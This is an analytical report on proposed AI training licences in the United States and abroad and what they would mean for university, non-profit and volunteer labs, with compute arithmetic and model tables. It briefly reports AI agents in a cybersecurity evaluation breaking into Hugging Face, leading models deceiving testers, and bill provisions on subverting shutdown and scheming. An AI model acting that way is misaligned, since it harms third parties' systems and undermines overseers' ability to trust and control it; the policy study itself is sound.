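# Licensing AI training and its effects on academic and open research

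## Training licences and the researchers they would reach

A training licence is a government permission that a laboratory must hold before training an AI model of a stated kind or size. Training without one is an offence, whatever the laboratory plans to do with the model. As of December 2026, no law in the United States requires a training licence. One bill before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would come close to requiring one, and the November elections made some form of AI legislation more likely. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the party's leaders want a bill, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

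Doctoral students, hospital research groups, non-profit institutes and volunteers working together remotely all train models, so a law that licenses training could apply to them as well as to the few very large companies its drafters have in mind. Whether it does will depend on how it defines training and where it sets the threshold for needing a licence.

### What training is, and how to measure it

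*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of an advanced model into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model on it, and deploying the model for use. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for using them to guess what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. Training software feeds in real text, compares each guess with the word that followed, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on trillions of words, the model can write software or pass a bar exam.

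Developers call this long first phase pre-training. Post-training is any further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to a good score. Both change the model's parameters, whereas running the model does not. A psychologist who puts ten thousand questions to a downloaded model and tabulates the answers is not training it, so a training licence would affect her only indirectly, because somebody else had to train the model first.

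Proposals that set a size limit usually state it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The total follows from two numbers: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every token that passes through. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. So, roughly:

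training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A university group that trains a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the usual chip for such comparisons, performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so the run would take one chip three and a half days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American proposals, would take the same chip about 8,000 years.

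A developer knows roughly how many operations training will take before it starts, because it has to book chips for a set number of weeks, and the owner of the data centre can check the total. This gives a count of operations one advantage over any test of the finished model, since nobody knows what the model will be able to do until training is well under way.

The number of operations used in training is still a crude measure of danger. Better data and methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and post-training can add considerable ability with a small fraction of the original compute. The measure also leaves open whether the original training counts when someone modifies an existing model, which matters more to universities than to companies. If a student uses 10^19 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify)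 that a company pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, a statute might count only the student's share or the sum of both.

### Four kinds of rule

Politicians and journalists use the word "licensing" for arrangements that would affect a laboratory very differently.

Registration is the lightest requirement. A developer tells the regulator who it is or what it is training, and the regulator cannot refuse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created such a duty, which the Institute for Law & AI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes in detail. Companies building or planning to build the most capable general-purpose models had to report on their training, on who held the weights, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional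 Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Registration duties remain elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

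Some laws require AI developers to publish plans for how they will test for and contain serious dangers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. None of the three requires developers to get permission before training a model. A federal counterpart exists only as a draft, which the Office of Rep. Trahan summarises in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

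Requiring approval before release gives the state a veto. China has had a similar requirement since 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before it offers many kinds of generative AI service to the public, but the rule does not cover research that never reaches the public.

The American position is less clear. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the President signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Later that month, OpenAI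 restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request, and did not launch it broadly before receiving approval in July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* draws the conclusion in its title from these events. The Center is a progressive think tank critical of the administration. Conner (2026) makes a similar argument in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions*, but also wrote the Center's piece, so the two are not independent. Still, the events themselves are hard to dismiss, and the Congressional Research Service, which works for both parties, also mentions that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. The government has not made public what it now asks of developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the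 voluntary framework in August without releasing it.

None of these steps restrained training, and a statutory veto over release is still only a proposal. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a federal testing programme, but AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as not enacted. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the bill's threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested approving models the way new medicines are approved, but met resistance from colleagues and industry.

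Requiring permission before training is also only a proposal in the United States. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as a permit system for work on "advanced" AI, with a threshold that the department could move. That reading seems right in effect, though the details would depend on rules the department would have to write if it were created.

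A president could not easily do the same alone, because a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The memorandum sketches a workaround in which the government uses emergency production powers to steer scarce chips towards companies that meet its conditions, but its author considers this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. The author considers export controls more promising, and the events of June 2026 supported that view. But these controls generally do not cover software that its makers publish without restriction, which is a notable gap for open research.

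The distinction between approval before release and permission before training is also not always clear. Smith points out that a regulator could require a licence only for deployment and still make it conditional on how the developer trained the model. A laboratory that hoped to release a model would then have to follow the training rules from the start. He also describes separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. A hardware licence could apply to a university's shared computing centre even if no single research group needed one.

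### Why before training?

The idea of licensing AI development entered American politics in 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. He added that new rules should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. In July Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement that could include licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models.

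Altman has since changed his position. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that by June 2026 Altman was urging Congress to reject mandatory approval, even at the point of release, and to pay for government testing instead. Three months later, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

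The safety argument for acting before a model is trained begins with how easily a trained model can be copied. It is a file, so anyone who obtains it can run it, modify it and pass it on, and no court order will recover every copy. Developers give up control when they publish the weights, but they can also lose it before deployment through theft. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a model from a badly secured computing cluster. Developers also have a poor record of understanding the models they have made. Smith called the science of evaluation "very much in its infancy" in 2024 and noted that leading companies were finding new capabilities and safety problems after deployment.

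Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 700 agents joined the attack. A regulator whose powers began at public release would have had no authority over that test. The argument for licensing training is that a government can be sure of stopping a model that might be dangerous only before it is trained.

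Officials must decide on a training licence when they know least about the model, because they cannot test it before it is trained. They have to guess what it will be like from the planned number of FLOP, the security of the building and the developer's record. Smith would have developers evaluate the model at regular intervals during training, which gives up some certainty for much better information.

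The argument is also weaker for models further behind the frontier. A university model cannot be recalled after release either, but if stronger models are already free to download, it gives malicious users little they did not already have. An exception would be a project that uses post-training to add a dangerous skill to a strong open-weight model or remove its safeguards, which can take very few FLOP.

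### The groups outside the large companies

University labs are the most numerous. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) reports that an academic with access to AI chips typically has between one and eight of them. Harvard had bought 384 H100s and Princeton 300, which put both among the best-equipped universities in the world. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. These figures are two years old, but a gap that wide explains why academics fine-tune open-weight models, trace how models arrive at answers, attack models to find weaknesses, and train small ones from scratch when they need to control every part of the training.

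Universities that want to train larger models form consortia and use public supercomputers. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, for example, released a language model called Apertus in 2025. BigScience, a volunteer collective of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022.

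Two non-profit labs publish material that matters a great deal to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle releases its OLMo models with the training data, the code and snapshots saved during training. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers and later became a non-profit. Its Pythia project trained 16 models of different sizes and saved 154 snapshots of each, so that other researchers could see how a behaviour emerged during training. Companies rarely publish such material about their best models.

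Many start-ups only post-train other people's open-weight models for a particular trade, while a few pre-train their own, sometimes across scattered computers with different owners.

These groups differ in who could apply for a licence. A university has lawyers and a research office, and Ai2 is an institution with a budget and an address. A volunteer collective may have nobody who can sign the form, pay the fee or answer for a breach. The largest group of researchers would never apply, because they work on models that others have trained. They would still lose their research material if a rule led Ai2 or a company to stop publishing weights, even if the rule didn't mention them.

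### Prohibition, delay and deterrence

A rule reduces research most directly when the law bans the work or the regulator refuses the licence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence outright and ban advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. How much research either ban would stop depends almost entirely on how superintelligence and advanced development are defined.

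Waiting for a licence can do harm even when every application succeeds. A six-month wait costs a company money, but it also uses up a sixth of a doctoral student's three-year grant, and another group may publish first. Academic projects also change direction as results come in. If a licence covers only one specified training run, each new idea requires a new application, and a group that trains forty small models a year could spend more time waiting than training.

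A rule can deter research without any decision by the regulator, because a researcher or the university's lawyer may read it and drop a project that may well have been lawful. Severe penalties combined with vague wording make this chilling effect worse. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes prison terms of up to 20 years, and its definition of superintelligence includes systems that people could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor would probably never read that definition as covering a university's fine-tuning experiment, but a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on that.

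Of the three kinds of loss, deterrence is the hardest to measure. Anyone can read a prohibition in the statute, and a regulator's files show delay as the number of days between application and decision, but deterred projects leave no such record. Counting them means asking researchers what they gave up, or comparing what a field published before and after a rule took effect, and both methods leave plenty of room for other explanations.

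## What proposed licences would require of a lab

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but its terms will probably come back. Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill.

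### What brings a lab under the bill

The bill would pause, and later license, work on "advanced" AI systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would cover it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would take about 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A company with 10,000 H100 chips could reach the threshold in about a month.

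Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, however few operations were used to train it. The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of the term. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the definition in the bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that equals a competent professional at many kinds of work could meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

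The bill's ban on "precursor" traits is the part most likely to affect existing models. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. A system that displays even one of them would be illegal. Schlangen quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: giving "uplift" to people who design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

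Schlangen argues that this ban would outlaw the leading models now in use. He points to the sponsors' press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". His inference is plausible but not certain, because a court might decide that automating the process of AI research means doing the whole job without people, which a model that writes much of a lab's code does not do. A court would have less room to read the trait of deceiving humans narrowly, since safety researchers have repeatedly caught leading models doing so in tests. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, it would also seem to cover a small model that a lab had deliberately taught to deceive.

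A lab can work out before training how many operations a run will use, but not which traits the system will have. Under a trigger based on traits, the lab could therefore find halfway through a run that it was already developing an illegal system.

### Charter, plan and inspection

At first, a lab planning a training run above 10^25 operations could not apply for a licence. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no date set for either. The last cabinet department Congress created, Homeland Security, opened about two months after President George W. Bush signed the law in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies and their staff. A department of AI would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well, and federal rules often take a year or more to write.

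"Fully staffed" is also a strange test, because few government departments ever fill every post. A president who opposed the new department could prolong the pause by not appointing anyone. An administration that disliked regulation would have to set up and staff the department before companies could resume work.

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Like a bank charter, it would authorize the company itself rather than a particular model. Stan describes charters as being for companies. If the department's rules let no other kind of organization hold one, a consortium of universities could not train an advanced model, even with an excellent safety plan.

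The company would then submit a plan before it began development. The department would decide what a plan has to contain, with scientific and technical advice from a new board of experts. Presumably officials would want to know the size of the run, where the chips are, how the lab protects the weights from theft, and which tests it will perform. The rules would also have to settle how far a lab may depart from its plan. Training runs go wrong, and engineers often change the mixture of data or restart from an earlier snapshot. If each change needed new approval, thousands of expensive chips could stand idle while the lab waited.

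During training, the department would check for dangerous capabilities. Sanders and Casar would have it monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. If a system turned out to be superintelligent, officials would supervise its destruction.

The provision on removal is meant to soften the trait ban a little. It suggests that the sponsors expect some labs to find a forbidden trait, train it away under supervision and continue working without anyone going to prison. But developers cannot yet remove an ability from a model and be sure that a little more training will not bring it back, so a lab could not prove to an inspector that it had permanently removed a trait.

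Finally, the department would have to approve the model before public deployment. A company that deployed the model only internally would not need this approval, but it would still be subject to the trait ban. Rules that begin only at release would not cover such internal deployment.

### Who could go to prison

A person who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a firm or revoking its right to do business. Attempts to break or get round the rules would also count as violations.

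The trait ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system. Taken literally, "possess" includes someone who downloaded an open-weight model but never trained it, and "fund" includes a foundation whose grant paid for the work. Training licences normally apply to the people who do the training, so the bill's treatment of possession and funding is closer to the law on illegal drugs or weapons.

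Schlangen points out that prosecutors would need to show only recklessness, not an intent to break the law. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. For example, a lab manager might learn from tests that a half-trained model sometimes deceives its testers, but decide to finish the training run because the deadline is close. A law that required intent might not reach her, because she did not want a deceptive model, but a recklessness standard probably would.

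Drafting the law this way makes sense because hardly anyone sets out to build a system that escapes control, so a law that punished only intention would almost never apply. But combined with traits as broad as these, the standard gives labs a reason to test less. Careful testing reveals risks that a team could later be guilty of ignoring, whereas a team that tests little can say it did not know. The bill would need firm testing duties to counter that incentive.

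### Reasons and objections

The sponsors argue mainly that the companies admit they don't fully control what they are making. Roll Call reports that Sanders called it irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced without full control of them, and that he feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar described cutting-edge AI as "less regulated than the average food truck". He also argues that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments that reflect how much risk it is willing to take.

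*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies signed on in support of the bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The employees' support shows that some people inside the industry are worried, but it is little evidence that the bill would work.

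The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, rejects nearly all of the bill in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Its analysts see the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Schlangen objects more specifically that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, rather than for harm it had done. This is true of every licence, and governments license explosives and nuclear material because waiting for the harm would be worse. His objection is stronger against the words "could lead to", which might describe almost any improvement in AI.

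Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, would accept much of what the sponsors want. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a new agency and can imagine a temporary pause that lasts for years. He opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He wrote before the sponsors published the full text, but the bill as introduced still makes the superintelligence ban permanent. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, likewise praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously and asked for a more measured approach.

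The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a pause in the United States would not stop a Chinese lab. President Trump describes AI as a race that America has to win. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would order the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them.

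### An international version with lower limits

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in both the United States and Britain. An agreement between countries would still need terms that let each check whether the others were complying, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted some in detail. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

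*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Under the draft agreement, a lab could train with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission. From 10^22 to 10^24, it would need advance approval from an international technical body. The agreement would ban training with more than 10^24 operations and post-training with more than 10^23.

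These limits are very low by present standards. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and would have needed approval. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, from 2024, took about 6 × 10^24, six times what the agreement would allow. The Sanders-Casar threshold for advanced systems is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training and a thousand times the level at which it would require approval.

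An application would include the training code and an estimate of the total operations, and the technical body's staff could inspect the training data. If the body did not answer within 30 days, the lab could begin training, unless the body had extended the deadline. The body could approve a set of small changes in advance to reduce the delays that a rigid plan would cause engineers. During training, it could ask for snapshots of the model and order a pause if tests showed worrying abilities.

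MIRI sets such low numbers because the agreement is meant to stop AI from becoming more dangerous until the world knows how to proceed safely, and a threshold near today's frontier would do little to achieve that. The low numbers also leave a margin for improving methods. Scher and colleagues believe that their terms would be enough to forestall superintelligence if states adopted them now, but warn that better development methods could weaken them. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, for example, a limit set ten times below the point of danger would lose its whole margin in about two years.

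Post-training has a lower limit because it begins with a model that is already capable. A lab that spends 10^23 operations on reinforcement learning does not have to teach the model English or programming first, so nearly all of that computation can go into new skills.

States that distrust each other also need something that inspectors can count. Training runs leave few traces outside the building, but chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Under the draft, the owner of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Inspectors could therefore leave smaller clusters unmonitored without much risk that someone was pre-training a forbidden model on one. The risk is greater for post-training,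 since an owner could pass 10^23 operations in six months.

Each government would enforce the agreement against its own labs. If a government broke the rules, the others could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, force. MIRI's draft would also restrict some research topics at any scale. Its training rules are more predictable for a lab than those in the Sanders-Casar bill, because the lab can use arithmetic to work out whether it needs permission, rather than having to judge whether a trait "could lead to" something else.

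### Testing as a condition of release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would leave labs free to train. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and neither chamber has debated it on the floor. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

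The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but only Congress could approve it. This gives labs below the threshold more security than they would have if a regulator could change it alone. The tests would look for signs of incidents such as loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

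Hawley and Blumenthal treat this programme as a first step. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. According to Legisletter, that plan would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, which could eventually affect the computing centres that universities share. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to the bill's provisions as reproduced on Congress.wiki. The testing programme could therefore lead to something stricter than a licence, though Congress would have to vote again.

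A Senate draft would instead let the federal government block unsafe models. A lab could then go ahead unless officials objected, whereas under a licence it must wait for their approval. A slow or understaffed office would therefore stop work under a licence but let every model through under a power to block. The power to block is easier for researchers, but safety would depend on officials noticing a dangerous model in time.

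### Does the United States already have a licence?

People disagree about whether the executive order of 2 June 2026 and the export controls on Anthropic's models that followed it amount to a licence, partly because they define the word differently.

Export law already works through licences. A company that wants to send a controlled item abroad applies to the Commerce Department, which can refuse. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A company with millions of users cannot easily sort them by nationality, which helps explain how an export control could cut off Americans' access to a model too. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022.

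Neither of the summer's restrictions became a lasting ban on a company's leading models. OpenAI's wait ended in July, and Anthropic now offers a later model in the Fable line, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. But after June, every company invited to share its models early knew what the government could do if a model alarmed it, which makes such an invitation hard to turn down.

It seems fair to call this an informal licence for release, which so far has affected very few companies. In some ways it is worse for them than a formal one. A statute would normally set out what a lab must submit, how long officials may take and where the lab can appeal, but no such rules were published with the June restrictions. It is not a training licence, though, because the order would not require a lab to ask permission before training a model.

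### State laws without a veto

The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get permission at any stage. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

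New York has set the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to The Paypers (November 2026). It can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own promises but cannot stop it from training.

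Under these laws, a lab can start a training run before telling the state about it. The revenue threshold matters at least as much as the threshold for computing operations, because university spin-offs and volunteer collectives don't earn $500 million a year. A group below the revenue threshold would be exempt from most of the duties even if it trained a very large model.

Congress could override some of these rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft released days after the June order, would override some state laws. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies at any level of government.

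California may also move beyond disclosure. In December Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would slow the largest companies without licensing them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would limit the share of its computing power a company could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents. A company also could not use a frontier model to automate its own research for a period after last changing the model's weights. The rules would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

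Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsoring organisations. The bill addresses the same danger as the Sanders-Casar ban on automated AI research, but its $1 billion spending threshold exempts every academic lab, regardless of what the lab's models can do.

The table sets the main measures side by side.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause and licence (bill) | 10^25 operations or more | Stop until the new department is ready; then hold a charter, submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
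| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: outright bans (bill) | Superintelligence, or any one of six precursor traits | Do not develop or deploy; for precursor traits, do not possess or fund either | As above; recklessness is enough |
| MIRI agreement (draft) | 10^22 operations; 10^24 for training and 10^23 for post-training; more than 16 H100-equivalents | Get approval from 10^22; stay below the two upper limits; register larger clusters | National enforcement against labs; sanctions or, in the last resort, force against states |
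| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Join federal testing before deployment | At least $1 million a day |
| Executive order of June 2026 (in force) | The most capable models | Voluntary: up to 30 days' early access for the government | None in the order; Commerce used export controls separately |
| California law (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
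| New York law (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

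## Which university training runs would need a licence, and what it would cost

MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for training runs of at least 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24, and the Sanders-Casar pause begins at 10^25. Whether a university's run falls under these rules depends mostly on how many operations it uses.

### Two ways to count a run

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. EleutherAI trained its largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11), or 2.2 × 10^22 operations.

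The other formula starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic that training uses. In one day of 86,400 seconds, a cluster the size of Princeton's, with 300 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform:

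300 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.03 × 10^22 operations

A single project using the whole machine would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a day, 10^24 in about 97 days and 10^25 in about 2.7 years. But many groups normally share the machine, and a group with a tenth of it would need about ten days to pass 10^22 and about 2.7 years to pass 10^24.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is right only if the chips run at peak speed throughout. At 40 per cent utilisation they would need five years. Utilisation can be even lower at small labs. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed several models on typical university hardware. With the training software at its default settings, training took six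 times as long as estimates based on peak speed, though careful tuning made up most of the difference. A regulator who assumed 40 per cent utilisation for every lab would overestimate how many operations some labs had performed.

The two formulas can also give different results for the same run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.1 × 10^24 operations by the first formula. The team used 512 H100s for nine and a half days and then 1,024 for another 35, at about 41 per cent utilisation, which comes to 1.4 × 10^24 by the hardware formula. The second figure is higher because the 41 per cent applies only when the chips are running normally, while the count of days includes crashes and restarts. Both figures put Olmo 3 above 10^24. But if a lab planned a run of 8 × 10^23, an inspector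 who relied on the cluster's schedule could estimate it at more than 10^24 and classify it as forbidden, when it should only need approval.

### Where real models fall

The table applies the first formula to models that universities, non-profits and volunteers have trained, except for the larger Apertus model, for which it uses the developers' published estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Under MIRI's draft |
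|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (EleutherAI, 2023) | 2.8 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Pythia-12B (EleutherAI, 2023) | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 | Approval |
| Olmicro 2.7B (Ai2, 2026) | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10^22 | Approval |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Apertus 8B (Swiss consortium, 2025) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Approval |
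| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2, 2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss consortium, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

None of these runs reaches the Sanders-Casar bill's size threshold of 10^25 operations. The closest is the 70-billion-parameter Apertus run, which *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) puts at 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 6 million chip-hours. A successor that used 50% more computation would pass the threshold, and the paper lists larger models first among its future directions. The threshold could therefore affect a university within one generation of models.

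At 10^22 operations, the rule would cover much more ordinary work. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents a suite of five small models, released on 30 November 2026, as a modern counterpart to Pythia for researchers with modest hardware. Pre-training the smallest took about a day on eight chips. The largest took a week on 128 and used more than eight times as many operations as MIRI would allow without approval. It has less than a quarter of Pythia-12B's parameters but took about four times as many operations to train, because developers now train small models on far more text than they did in 2023.

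A regulator would have to decide whether a suite of models is one run or many. EleutherAI trained Pythia in eight sizes, each in two versions. Only the two largest sizes exceed the 10^22 FLOP threshold, so the group would have needed four approvals if the rule applied to each run separately. If it applied to the total for all 16 runs, about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, the whole suite would have needed approval, including the smallest model.

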